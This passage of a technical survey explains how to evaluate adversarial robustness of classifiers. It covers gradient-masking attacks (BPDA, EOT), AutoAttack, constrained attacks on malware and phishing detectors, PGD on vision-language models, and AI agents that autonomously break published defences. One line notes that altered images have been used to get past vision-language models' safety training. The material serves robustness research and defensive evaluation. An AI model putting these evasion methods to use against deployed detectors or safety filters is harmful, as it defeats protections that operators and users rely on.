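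*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) builds these conditions into a benchmark. It wraps the model in code that counts every forward and backward pass, stops the attack at a fixed limit, and keeps the best adversarial example found. The team tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks and found five programming errors. Different implementations of the same attack sometimes gave significantly different results, so a fair comparison also requires naming the library and version.

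The benchmark combines all the attacks image by image, taking the smallest successful change for each, and scores an attack by how close it comes to this combined result:

$$\text{optimality}=\frac{\rho_0\varepsilon_0-A_{\text{attack}}}{\rho_0\varepsilon_0-A_{\text{best}}},$$

where $\rho_0$ is accuracy on unmodified images, $\varepsilon_0$ is the smallest budget at which the combined attack leaves no image correct, and each $A$ is the area under a curve of accuracy against budget up to that point. If accuracy starts at 90%, $\varepsilon_0$ is 0.1, and the areas are 0.045 for the attack and 0.03 for the combination, the score is (0.09 − 0.045) / (0.09 − 0.03) = 0.75.

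Cinà and colleagues rank attacks separately in each norm. FGSM and PGD belong in an L-infinity comparison at the same values of ε, and JSMA belongs in an L0 comparison with attacks such as σ-zero or Sparse-RS.

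## Checking that measured robustness is real, and reporting it

In 2016, a training method called defensive distillation appeared to defeat JSMA. Its developers, Papernot and colleagues, reported that it cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then attacked distilled networks with three new methods, one each for the L0, L2 and L-infinity norms, and all three succeeded on every image. The distilled networks still had adversarial examples that the earlier attacks had failed to find.

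### How distillation removed the gradient

Defensive distillation divides the logits by a constant T, called the temperature, before applying softmax. The method has four steps:

1. Train a network at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Record the probabilities that this network gives for each training image at the same temperature.
3. Train a second network of the same shape to reproduce those probabilities, again at the high temperature.
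4. Use the second network to classify new images at a temperature of 1.

Suppose a two-class network learns to give the right class a probability of 90%. This takes a gap of 2.2 between the logits at a temperature of 1, and 220 at a temperature of 100. The gap is still 220 when the temperature returns to 1, so the wrong class gets a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁹⁶, which a computer rounds to zero. In Carlini and Wagner's tests, the sum of the logits' absolute values averaged 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one.

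If JSMA uses a distilled network's probabilities, their derivatives round to zero and every pixel scores zero. The 2013 L-BFGS attack and FGSM also fail on this network because the gradient of the loss is almost always zero. Dividing the logits by the distillation temperature T before computing the loss fixes L-BFGS. It also restores the gradient for FGSM, but the distilled network still resisted that attack, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

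They also blamed large logits for JSMA's failure when it used logits, arguing that large logits magnify the harm done by weighting every class equally. But scaling alone can't be the cause, because multiplying every logit by 100 multiplies the score of every pair of pixels by 10,000, so the attack still chooses the same pairs. In later tests of maximal JSMA, attacks with logits did break distilled networks, which is consistent with this.

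Carlini and Wagner used their own attacks to measure how much robustness distillation actually added. The table gives the average size of the input changes that made the network output a randomly chosen target class.

| Norm | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L-infinity | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

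"Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks" concluded that defensive distillation had almost no value. That is fair for MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 distillation raised the L2 and L-infinity distances needed to fool the network by about 80%. The distilled network was still easy to break, because the average L-infinity change needed was 0.023, below the usual budget of 0.031.

Raising the temperature in defensive distillation made the defence look better without making it stronger. In the original tests on MNIST, the attack succeeded 91% of the time at a temperature of 1, 24% at 5 and 0.5% at 100. Carlini and Wagner saw the same decline with JSMA. With their L2 attack, temperature had almost no correlation (−0.05) with the average distance to an adversarial example.

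They also broke distillation without using the distilled network's gradients. They attacked an ordinary network until the target class's logit exceeded every other logit by a margin κ, then tried the resulting images on the distilled network. At κ = 40, all of them fooled it too. A margin of about 20 was enough for nearly all images to transfer between two ordinary networks.

### Three kinds of obfuscated gradients

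Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that many newer defences had a similar problem. They examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which is their term for gradient masking that results from the design of the defence. They distinguish three kinds:

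- Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect, for example because the defence rounds its input or is numerically unstable.
- Stochastic gradients vary from run to run because the defence randomly changes the input or the network.
- Exploding or vanishing gradients become too large or too small to use because they pass through a very long computation, such as a loop that repeatedly feeds a network's output back into it.

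The researchers introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) to attack defences that shatter gradients. BPDA runs the real defence when it computes the model's output, but replaces the step that blocks the gradient with a smooth substitute when it computes the gradient. Suppose a defence rounds each pixel to 0 or 1, and a model would answer wrongly if a pixel with a value of 0.47 became 1. Rounding has a derivative of zero here, so PGD never moves the pixel. BPDA can compute the gradient as if rounding left the pixel unchanged, and PGD then raises the pixel. Two steps of 0.02 bring it to 0.51, which the real defence rounds to 1.

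The substitute belongs only in the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues also used it in the forward pass, the attack was much weaker against one defence and did not work at all against another. BPDA also often needs more steps than an ordinary attack because its gradients are approximate.

Expectation over transformation (EOT) handles stochastic gradients by averaging the gradient over many random draws. This average equals the gradient of the average output, so the attack follows a direction that works against the defence across draws, not just against one. If the draws are independent, averaging 20 of them reduces the noise in the gradient by a factor of √20, or about 4.5.

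If a defence runs an optimisation loop on the input, the attacker can restrict the search to inputs that the loop would leave unchanged. The attacker writes the input as a differentiable function of other variables and adjusts those variables instead, so the gradient does not have to pass through the loop.

With these methods, Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven defences completely and one partially. Without the adversarial training that some of them added, four of the six had 0% accuracy under attack, and the other two had 5% and 9%. The seventh kept 55% accuracy on MNIST. The researchers showed that its underlying principle offered no protection, but the theoretically best attack failed because of imperfections in the actual system. The two defences without obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training. The CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy at ε =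 0.031, and cascade adversarial training kept 15% at ε = 0.015.

### Six checks on an attack

An evaluator can look for gradient masking with these checks, which start with the simplest:

1. Raise ε until accuracy reaches zero. If it doesn't, the attack is failing, because no model can withstand unlimited changes.
2. Add steps and restarts until accuracy stops falling. This rules out an attack that stopped too early.
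3. Compare the iterative attack with a single step. If the single step is stronger, the iterative attack is probably stuck or has the wrong settings.
4. Compare white-box attacks with transferred examples, a gradient-free attack and random sampling. If any of these does better, the gradients are misleading the white-box attack.
5. Repeat the attack with another loss. This rules out a failure specific to one loss, such as cross-entropy rounding to zero.
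6. Design an adaptive attack for the particular defence. This tests whether the defence works only against attackers who don't know how it works.

The first check is to run the attack with a large ε. At ε = 0.5, the attacker can turn every image the same grey, so accuracy on a test set with ten equally common classes can't exceed 10%. At ε = 1, the attacker can produce any image, including one that the model assigns to another class, so accuracy should be 0%. Accuracy should also fall steadily as ε grows. For JSMA, the equivalent test is to remove the limit on the number of pixels it can change.

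Passing the second check does not prove the attack is strong, since PGD can get stuck. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 steps, depending on how long the attack took to converge. The earlier table of FGSM and PGD patterns lists the likely causes of each result of the third check.

A model can fail the fourth check and still be robust. Croce and Hein ran the gradient-free Square Attack on nine MNIST models. It reduced accuracy further than any of their gradient attacks on eight of them and tied on the ninth, which had no robustness. Yet most of the nine still had more than 87% accuracy against all the attacks combined. Failing the check shows that the white-box accuracy is too high, but not by how much. For random sampling, Athalye and colleagues suggest trying at least 100,000 points within the budget. If the gradient attack found no adversarial example for an image, random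 sampling should not find one either.

Changing the attack's loss can greatly change the measured robust accuracy. Wang and Zhang reported 66.9% robust accuracy for their CIFAR-10 defence. Croce and Hein measured 69.62% using Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, but only 29.73% with a targeted form of their DLR loss. An evaluator who used only cross-entropy would have seemed to confirm the published figure.

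*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) gives an example of the sixth check. It tests defences for AI agents that read web pages as images. With JPEG compression, accuracy was 40.0% against an attacker who did not know the defence, but fell to 8.3% when the attacker used BPDA to get a gradient through the compression. With random noise added to the image, accuracy was 39.6% against the first attacker and 12.1% against an attacker who averaged the gradient over two noise draws at each step.

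Athalye and colleagues caution that their warning signs may not cover every case of masked gradients. Croce and Hein found that even papers that tried to follow published evaluation guidelines sometimes overestimated robustness. Passing all six checks makes a result more credible, but the measured robustness is still an upper bound on the true robustness.

### Finding out why an attack failed

These checks can show that an attack is weak without showing what to change. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, therefore developed six indicators that an evaluator can compute automatically, each of which points to a repair:

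| Indicator | What it detects | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or does not exist | Use BPDA or another loss |
| Unstable predictions | The output varies randomly, or changes sharply between nearby inputs | Average over several evaluations |
| Silent success | The attack found an adversarial example but returned a different point | Save every success |
| Incomplete optimisation | The attack was still making progress when it ended | Add steps or change the step size |
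| Transfer failure | Examples work on the model used to create them, but not on the defended model | Attack the defended model directly |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even without a budget | Change the loss or the attack |

Silent success is a programming error unrelated to the model. The earlier one-dimensional PGD example with a step of 0.3 shows how it can happen. Pintor and colleagues tested the indicators on more than 15 models from three application areas.

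The indicators measure how the search went, so they can fail to detect an attack that successfully optimizes the wrong objective. For example, an attack can reach a high cross-entropy loss while the model still classifies the input correctly. An evaluator should therefore repeat the attack with another loss even when every indicator looks normal.

### Comparing PGD with an exact answer

Exact verification can show how tight an attack's bound is on a small network. Once we know which ReLU units output zero, the network is linear and an adversarial example is easy to find or rule out. A verifier represents each unit's state as a binary variable and searches the combinations. With *n* undecided units there are up to 2ⁿ combinations, but the verifier can rule out large groups of them at once.

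*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) applied this method to an MNIST network at ε = 0.1. They found adversarial examples for 4.38% of the test images and proved that none existed for the rest, so the network's exact robust accuracy was 95.62%. Across the networks they tested, the verifier found more adversarial examples than a strong gradient attack did.

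Croce and Hein's survey includes an MNIST model by Zhang and colleagues that comes with a proof that its robust accuracy at ε = 0.3 is at least 93.32%. We can compare this with the upper bounds from the attacks:

| Method | Bound on robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | at most 95.32% |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | at most 94.88% |
| Square Attack | at most 93.97% |
| All attacks, image by image | at most 93.96% |
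| Verification | at least 93.32% |

The true robust accuracy is therefore between 93.32% and 93.96%, which leaves 64 of the 10,000 test images undecided. The better of the two Auto-PGD attacks overstated it by 0.9 to 1.6 percentage points.

This is good evidence that attacks can give tight bounds, but only for models that a verifier can handle. It provides little evidence about how PGD performs on a large network or on a defence with masked gradients.

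### AutoAttack and its 2020 survey

Researchers who choose their own attack settings can easily choose weak ones. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack as a minimum test that needs no tuning. It runs four attacks on each image:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, run once for 100 steps.
- Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss, run for 100 steps against each of nine target classes.
- FAB, also run for 100 steps against each of nine target classes.
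- Square Attack, with up to 5,000 queries.

The nine targets are the wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image. For target class $t$, the DLR loss becomes

$$-\frac{z_y-z_t}{z_{(1)}-\tfrac12\big(z_{(3)}+z_{(4)}\big)},$$

where $z_y$ is the true class's logit and $z_{(k)}$ is the *k*-th highest logit. Trying each target separately helped considerably on some models. On a CIFAR-10 defence by Kim and Wang, Auto-PGD with the untargeted DLR loss left 48.41% accuracy, while the targeted version left 35.93%.

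AutoAttack combines the results of its four attacks image by image, which matters because three of them failed badly on at least one model. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy fell short of the best single attack on the same model by up to 89 percentage points, Square Attack by up to 70 and FAB by up to 59. Auto-PGD with targeted DLR was always within 12 percentage points of the best.

Croce and Hein tested 49 deterministic models from recent papers, using the original weights when they could get them. For all but one, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the paper had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. For an MNIST model by Taghanaki and colleagues, the reported robust accuracy was 64.25%, and AutoAttack reduced it to 0%.

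The exception was a CIFAR-10 model by Qin and colleagues, who reported a result 0.03 points lower than AutoAttack's. They used 180 restarts of 200 steps each, or 36,000 gradient steps for an image that survived them all. AutoAttack uses about 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 queries on such an image, so its result was nearly the same with much less computation.

The survey also tested nine randomised models, averaging the gradient over 20 computations at every step. Seven scored more than 10 percentage points below their published results. One, by Grathwohl and colleagues, fell from 47.6% to 9.92%.

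These corrections changed the ranking of defences as well as their scores. Wang and Zhang reported 66.9% robust accuracy for their model, far above the 47.04% reported for the model of Mądry and colleagues. AutoAttack lowered these figures to 26.93% and 44.04%.

### Where AutoAttack fails

Three of AutoAttack's four attacks need useful gradients, so a defence that masks them can leave it relying mostly on the fourth, Square Attack. Croce and colleagues therefore restrict entries to RobustBench, which uses AutoAttack. A model must generally have nonzero gradients with respect to its input, must always give the same output for the same input, and must not run an optimisation loop when making a prediction. They argue that, unless its robustness is proven, a defence that breaks these rules usually makes gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness.

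A model can satisfy these rules and still get too high a score. MeanSparse modifies a trained network to suppress small variations in its internal features around their averages. RobustBench lists its CIFAR-10 accuracy as 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first. Auto-PGD with BPDA lowered this to 73.10%, below the 73.71% of the model by Bartoldson and colleagues. RobustBench lists a similar drop on CIFAR-100, from 44.78% under AutoAttack to 42.25% with BPDA, below the leader's 42.66%. AutoAttack overstated robustness by only two to three points in each case, but this changed which model came first.

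Robustness is harder to measure for diffusion-based purification, which adds noise to an image and then uses a generative model to remove it, in the hope of removing the adversarial change as well. The process is random and has many steps, so it can produce both stochastic and vanishing gradients. *AMRM-Pure* (2026), which proposes such a defence, cites several studies showing that AutoAttack overestimates the robustness of diffusion models, and one showing that PGD with EOT is more effective. It still uses AutoAttack, with gradients computed through the full defence, when comparing its defence with adversarial training, to keep the results comparable. Its robust accuracies may therefore be too high.

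Developers can also tune a defence until it does well against AutoAttack in particular. To guard against this, RobustBench accepts results from adaptive attacks and ranks each model by the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found. The best entries in its tables as of May 2026 were:

| Dataset and budget | Leading model | Unattacked | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity, 8/255 | Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
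| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | Wang and colleagues, 2023 | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity, 8/255 | Wang and colleagues, 2023 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity, 4/255 | MIMIR, 2023 | 78.62% | 59.68% |

Wang and colleagues improved adversarial training by adding images generated by diffusion models, including 50 million for CIFAR-100. MIMIR trains an image transformer partly by hiding regions of its input. None of the four leaders is newer than 2024. Either progress on these benchmarks has slowed or researchers have submitted fewer strong models to them.

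### Using language models to break defences

Croce and colleagues point out that adaptive attacks take a lot of time and are not standardised, since each one is designed for a particular defence. Language models that can write and test code may reduce this work. In the benchmark *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a language model is given the paper and code for a defence and has to produce adversarial examples that defeat it.

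To find the defences, they searched nearly all of the 612,495 papers posted to a preprint server over ten years and selected 211 varied defences with public code. Most of the code did not run even after a few hours of work, usually because it needed outdated software or lacked instructions, which left 51 working implementations from 46 papers. They added 24 defences from a self-study course that had rewritten published methods as short, clear exercises.

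In the first results, from March 2025, the best agent on the exercises broke 75% of them but only 13% of the real implementations. In the final version, published that July, Carlini and colleagues reported that a combination of agents broke 87% of the exercises and 37% of the real implementations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 did almost equally well on the exercises (75% and 79%), but Opus 4 broke 30% of the real implementations and Sonnet only 13%. Success on clean exercises was therefore a poor guide to success on ordinary research code.

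Some of the defences already had published attacks, which the models might have seen in training. This probably did not inflate the March results much, because giving a model the attack paper did not significantly raise its success rate. The researchers caution that breaking one of their implementations does not prove that the original defence is broken, since they may have simplified it or used poor settings.

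These results come from models that are more than a year old, and current models would probably break more of the defences. *Claudini* (2026) reports that an AI agent, without human help, designed attacks on language models that outperformed existing methods, and argues that such automated research should become the minimum standard for testing a defence. For image classifiers, an evaluator could run such an agent after AutoAttack and before claiming that a new defence is robust. If the agent failed to break the defence, that would give only limited reassurance, as with any other attack.

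### Why averages over attacks mislead

*DEEPSEC* (Ling, Ji and colleagues, 2019) tried to make evaluations uniform by testing 13 defences against 16 attacks on a single platform. In *A critique of the DeepSec Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning Models*, Carlini (2019) argued that its results were misleading. The platform created its adversarial examples on undefended models, so it never tested an attacker who knew the defence. It implemented some attacks and defences incorrectly. It also scored each defence by its average accuracy over the attacks instead of its accuracy under the most effective one.

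An attacker doesn't choose an attack at random, so the average describes nobody's chance of success. It can also rank defences in the wrong order, as Croce and Hein's results for two CIFAR-10 models show:

| Attack | Zhang and Xu | Mądry and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 71.40% | 44.75% |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 37.54% | 44.28% |
| FAB | 38.99% | 44.75% |
| Square Attack | 66.88% | 53.10% |
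| Average | 53.70% | 46.72% |
| All attacks, image by image | 36.45% | 44.04% |

Zhang and Xu's model leads by seven points on average across the attacks but trails by almost eight when every attack is tried on each image. Two of the attacks happen to work badly on it, which raises its average. Adding more weak attacks would raise the average further without making the model safer.

### Sample size and uncertainty

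A robust accuracy measured on a sample of test images has a sampling error. For accuracy *p* on *N* randomly chosen images, an approximate 95% interval is

$$p\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}.$$

At an accuracy of 50%, the margin is 14 percentage points with 50 images, 4.3 with 512 (the sample size in *AMRM-Pure*), 3.1 with 1,000 and 1.0 with 10,000. The formula is unreliable for small samples when accuracy is close to 0% or 100%.

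RobustBench's tutorial shows how misleading a small sample can be. A model by Carmon and colleagues has 52% accuracy on 50 images under two of AutoAttack's four attacks, and 59.53% on the full test set under all four. The first figure is lower because those 50 images happened to be harder, not because the two attacks are stronger than all four. Its 95% interval runs from about 38% to 66%.

When two models are tested on the same images, the difference in their accuracy needs its own interval. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* compared two versions of a defence on 60 pages. One kept 87.5% accuracy (interval 79.2% to 94.2%) and the other 84.2% (75.0% to 92.5%). The difference was 3.3 percentage points, with an interval from −1.7 to 9.2. This interval is narrower than the separate intervals might suggest, because the two versions often succeed or fail on the same pages. It still includes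 zero, so the test does not show that either version is better.

These intervals don't account for stronger attacks. If AutoAttack leaves 50% accuracy on 10,000 images, the interval from 49% to 51% covers only accuracy under AutoAttack, and robust accuracy could be far lower. Randomness in the model or its training adds uncertainty. Croce and Hein ran each randomised model five times and reported the average and standard deviation. To compare training methods, an evaluator needs several independently trained networks for each method.

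### A model report

The following report on an invented CIFAR-10 network contains what another laboratory would need to repeat the test.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Adversarially trained network, with a link to the exact weights; normalisation is the first layer |
| Data | All 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images |
| Threat model | White-box, untargeted, L-infinity, ε = 8/255 |
| Pixel scale | 0 to 1, before normalisation; largest change in the saved images 0.0314 |
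| Accuracy without attack | 85.0% |
| FGSM | One step of 8/255, cross-entropy: 57.2% |
| PGD | 100 steps of 2/255, random start, 5 restarts, cross-entropy, every success saved: 51.3% |
| PGD, second loss | Same settings, DLR loss: 50.6% |
| AutoAttack | Standard version, with the software release: 47.8% |
| Adaptive attack | None, because the model has no randomness or non-differentiable steps |
| All attacks, image by image | 47.6%, with a 95% interval from 46.6% to 48.6% |
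| Checks | 0% accuracy at ε = 1; 1,000 PGD steps lower accuracy by 0.1 points; Square Attack alone leaves 56.0%; examples from an ordinary network leave 83.1% |

The headline should give robust accuracy as "at most 47.6%" at this budget. Publishing the altered images lets others confirm the successful attacks without rerunning them. The table should include a curve of accuracy against ε alongside it, because every entry except the first check is for a single budget.

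For a JSMA result, the evaluator should state θ, the limit on changes, whether that limit counts pixels or colour values, whether the attack used logits or probabilities, which target classes it tried, and the library and version used. The evaluator should also report the median number of changes, whether that median includes failed attacks, and a σ-zero or Sparse-RS result on the same images.

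## Using the attacks on tabular data, malware detectors and vision-language models

An image file can store any combination of pixel values, so any perturbation within the valid range produces an image that somebody could submit. But many changes to a table row, or to the features that a malware detector extracts from an app, describe something that could not exist. Vision-language models take ordinary images but answer in text, so the evaluator has to decide which loss to increase and what counts as a wrong answer.

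### A record that cannot exist

Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025), in *CaFA*, distinguish the problem space, which contains real objects such as web pages, from the feature space, which contains the lists of numbers that a model receives. Their example is a phishing page that imitates Google. An attack that considers only the numbers might change the page's record to include these values:

| Feature | Value after the attack | Why no page can have it |
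|---|---|---|
| Page uses the mailto function | 0.5 | A page either uses it (1) or does not (0) |
| Share of links that are empty | 100% | Conflicts with the next row |
| Share of links that lead to other sites | 20% | If every link is empty, none can lead anywhere |

Nobody can build the page this record describes, even though the detector may classify it as harmless. Rounding the first value to 0 or 1 makes that value possible. To fix the links, the attacker has to change one of the two shares, and the detector may then flag the page again.

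*Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a literature review, sorts such rules into three groups. Mutability constraints state which features the attacker can change, structural constraints cover types, ranges and encodings, and the third group covers relationships between features. The review found 13 studies that address all three.

These rules change what an attack measures. On images, accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy. On a table, PGD that ignores the rules can produce impossible records, and counting these as failures makes the measured accuracy too low. It can also miss possible records that would fool the model, which makes the measured accuracy too high. The measured accuracy is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on accuracy against attacks someone could carry out.

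Norms are also poorly suited to tabular data, because an L-infinity or L2 budget treats a binary feature like one with a wide range, and an L0 budget ignores how far each feature moves. Ben-Tov and colleagues therefore count the changed features and measure the largest change on a standardised scale.

### Adapting PGD to the rules

PGD can take the rules into account by treating violations as part of the loss. In its simplest form, the attack maximises

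$$L(\theta,x+\delta,y)-\lambda\sum_j g_j(x+\delta),$$

where $g_j$ is zero when the record obeys rule *j* and grows as the record departs from it, and λ sets the weight of the rules. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023) describes attacks of this kind. They apply the norm limit only to features that the attacker can change, and a separate checker tests whether the finished record obeys the rules. If one feature is a function of others, a repair step sets it to the value that the others require.

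Suppose a network connection sends 10 packets totaling 6,000 bytes, an average of 600 bytes per packet. The attack raises the total to 6,600 and lowers the average to 570, because each change raises the loss. The repair step then sets the average to 660 to match the new total, so the average ends up above its original value instead of below it. The evaluator therefore has to run the model again after the repair and count a success only if the answer is still wrong.

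Ben-Tov and colleagues use software to find the rules that valid records must satisfy. It extracts them from the data as denial constraints, each of which lists conditions that cannot all hold for a pair of records. Their attack first runs a version of PGD that respects feature types and ranges, then uses a logic solver to move the result to a record that satisfies the constraints while trying to keep the model's answer wrong.

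Researchers disagree about how much such rules protect a model. In an earlier study, Sheatsley and colleagues used constraints from another algorithm, found low attack success rates, and argued that the constraints made models more robust. With constraints from the same algorithm, Ben-Tov and colleagues' version of PGD succeeded on 87.6% of records, compared with at most 60.0% before. At least part of the apparent robustness was therefore due to a weak attack, as it was with many image defences.

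Rules mined from data are only approximate, so the attack can still produce impossible records when the rules are incomplete and will miss possible ones when they are too strict. Ben-Tov and colleagues also tried to turn their altered records into phishing pages, and succeeded more often than with records from earlier methods. This is better evidence than checking records against the mined rules, because an attacker would have to build the page.

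### Malware detectors and one-way changes

Many malware detectors represent an app as a long list of binary features, such as the permissions it requests. An attacker can usually add a permission without harming the program, but removing one that the program needs may stop it from working. The version of JSMA that only brightens pixels can be used here without changes, because it would only switch features on.

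The restriction can change the result considerably. Suppose a simple detector flags any app that scores above zero, and a malicious app scores 2.

| Possible change | Effect on the score | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| Remove permission to send text messages | −3 | No, the malware needs it |
| Add in-app payments | −1.5 | Yes |
| Add camera access | −1 | Yes |

An attacker who can only add features has to add two to evade the detector, although removing one would be enough. A test that allowed removals would therefore give an L0 distance of 1 instead of 2. If adding a feature could never lower the score, this attacker could never succeed, but the detector could not use the presence of a feature as evidence that an app is harmless.

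*Adversarial Examples for Malware Detection* (Grosse, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) adapted JSMA to a neural network trained on DREBIN, a collection of Android apps. At each step, the attack added the absent feature with the largest derivative towards the "benign" class, up to 20 in total. To keep the malware working, it added only features from the manifest, the file in which an app declares its permissions and components. The network misclassified 63% of the malware samples.

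That result is now mostly of historical interest, because later researchers required an attack to do more than produce a plausible list of features. Adding one feature to a real program can add others. If the attacker inserts code that uses the camera, for example, the detector may also record the functions that code calls, some of which may look suspicious. NIST (2025), in the final edition of the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, credits Pierazzi and colleagues with defining such attacks in the problem space and building working adversarial Android malware. It also describes FENCE, a gradient attack that handles dependencies between features in network traffic. Both FENCE's developers and Sheatsley and colleagues found that attacks designed for continuous data produced infeasible examples when applied directly.

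Real attackers may not use gradients. NIST describes a study in which Apruzzese and colleagues examined 4,600 images that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and passed to human analysts. They identified 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made with simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring. A gradient attack measures how badly a detector can fail within a budget, so it provides little evidence of how often criminals will exploit that weakness or whether they will stay within the budget.

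### Which loss PGD raises when the output is text

A vision-language model has an image encoder, which turns a picture into lists of numbers, and a language model that uses these lists and a written question to produce an answer. It writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For an answer $y_1,\dots,y_T$ to question *q* about image *x*, the cross-entropy loss is

$$L(x)=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p\big(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},x,q\big).$$

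An untargeted attack on a vision-language model raises the loss for the correct answer, and a targeted one lowers the loss for a text the attacker has chosen. Backpropagation carries the gradient through the language model and the image encoder to the pixels. PGD then changes the image as usual and leaves the question unchanged.

When a model outputs text, an attack can raise the cross-entropy loss while changing only the wording of the answer. Suppose the correct answer is "red bus", and the model gives its two words probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9. The loss is −ln 0.72 = 0.33. If an altered image lowers the probability of "red" to 0.2, the loss rises to −ln 0.18 = 1.71. But the model's most likely answer may now be "a red bus", which is still correct.

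### The 2025 study of two open models

In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) ran untargeted L-infinity PGD on two vision-language models with public weights. LLaVA-1.5-13B connects its image encoder to a language model through a simple projection layer. Llama 3.2 Vision has a larger encoder and feeds its output into several layers of the language model. They used 500 questions about photographs from VQA v2, a standard dataset.

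| Budget | LLaVA-1.5 accuracy | Llama 3.2 Vision accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87.4% | 42.8% |
| 2/255 | 80.4% | 36.2% |
| 8/255 | 79.0% | 33.0% |
| 16/255 | 76.8% | 36.2% |
| 128/255 | 67.4% | 37.4% |
| 255/255 | 51.4% | 31.4% |

The last Llama result comes from a separate run in which accuracy without an attack was 41.6%.

These results show that small perturbations can cause errors in both models, but the upper bounds they give on robust accuracy are probably very loose. At 255/255, the attacker can replace the photograph with any other image. The models may answer some questions correctly from the text alone, but for a question about the colour of a bus, the attacker could submit a picture of a bus in another colour. LLaVA still answered half the questions correctly at this budget, so the attack missed easy successes. Llama's accuracy also rose from 33.0% to 37.4% as the budget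 grew from 8/255 to 128/255, which again suggests a weak attack, although with 500 questions some of the increase could be chance.

Several of the settings might explain this result. The attack took only 5 steps at the smallest budget and 30 at the largest. Fox and colleagues describe the loss as the cross-entropy of the output text, but they do not specify whether that text is the human answer or the model's original one. They ran the models in 16-bit precision, in which small gradients round to zero sooner than in the usual 32-bit format. Their scoring was also lenient, because an answer counted as correct if it contained a human answer or was part of one. For example, "no" would count as correct if the human answer was "snow".

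Fox and colleagues' comparison of Llama and LLaVA is weak evidence about which design is more robust. They conclude that Llama was more robust in their setup because it lost at most 10.4 percentage points of accuracy, while LLaVA lost up to 36.0. But Llama started with far fewer correct answers. At 8/255 it lost 23% of them, while LLaVA lost 10% of its own. Meta had also reported 75.2% accuracy for Llama on the full dataset, and Fox and colleagues think their prompts or image processing probably caused most of the gap between that figure and their own.

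Earlier studies that Fox and colleagues review found much greater vulnerability. Schlarmann and Hein reported in 2023 that an attacker could fully control the captions written by OpenFlamingo, another open model, with perturbations of 1/255. In the same year, Dong and colleagues fooled commercial models without access to their weights. Their attacks succeeded on 22% of image descriptions by Google's Bard and 45% of those by GPT-4V. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found in 2024 that neither higher image resolution nor a larger language model improved robustness. Researchers have also used altered images to get around models' safety training.

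Anyone evaluating a vision-language model should include every resizing and compression step in the attack, as the 2026 tests of JPEG compression for web-reading agents did. They should also measure accuracy with a blank image to find out how many questions the model can answer without the picture.

### An FGSM score in a clinical audit

Eniolade (2026), in *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, tested whether AI agents can carry out a security audit without human help. Each agent received a trained clinical model, patient data and a written specification, and had to write the code for four tests. The clinical models diagnosed breast cancer or predicted death in intensive care. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 completed all 18 of their runs, and the older GPT-4o completed 11 of 18.

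The audit combines the four results into a score from 0 to 100:

$$\text{SPS}=100\,\big(0.35\,s_{\text{FGSM}}+0.25\,s_{\text{privacy}}+0.20\,s_{\text{calibration}}+0.20\,s_{\text{boundary}}\big).$$

The privacy test checks whether patients in the training data can be identified, and the calibration test checks whether predicted risks match actual outcomes. The boundary test moves a record towards one of the opposite class and counts the steps until the answer changes. A total of 80 or more is rated "production", and a total below 65 is rated "not recommended".

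FGSM has the largest weight and is the only gradient-based test. It uses AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. AUROC is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing. The FGSM score is 1 minus the drop in AUROC under attack, with a minimum of 0.

| Clinical model | Cancer: FGSM score | Cancer: total | Intensive care: FGSM score | Intensive care: total |
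|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.004 | 56.84 | 0.767 | 55.60 |
| Random forest | 0.521 | 71.21 | 0.324 | 59.60 |
| XGBoost, adversarially trained | 1.000 | 90.41 | 1.000 | 77.71 |

A score near 0 means that the attack reversed the model's ranking. FGSM did this almost completely to the logistic regression for cancer, which lost 0.996 of its AUROC. Under the formula, a fall from perfect ranking to guessing would give a score of 0.5, not near 0 as Eniolade writes.

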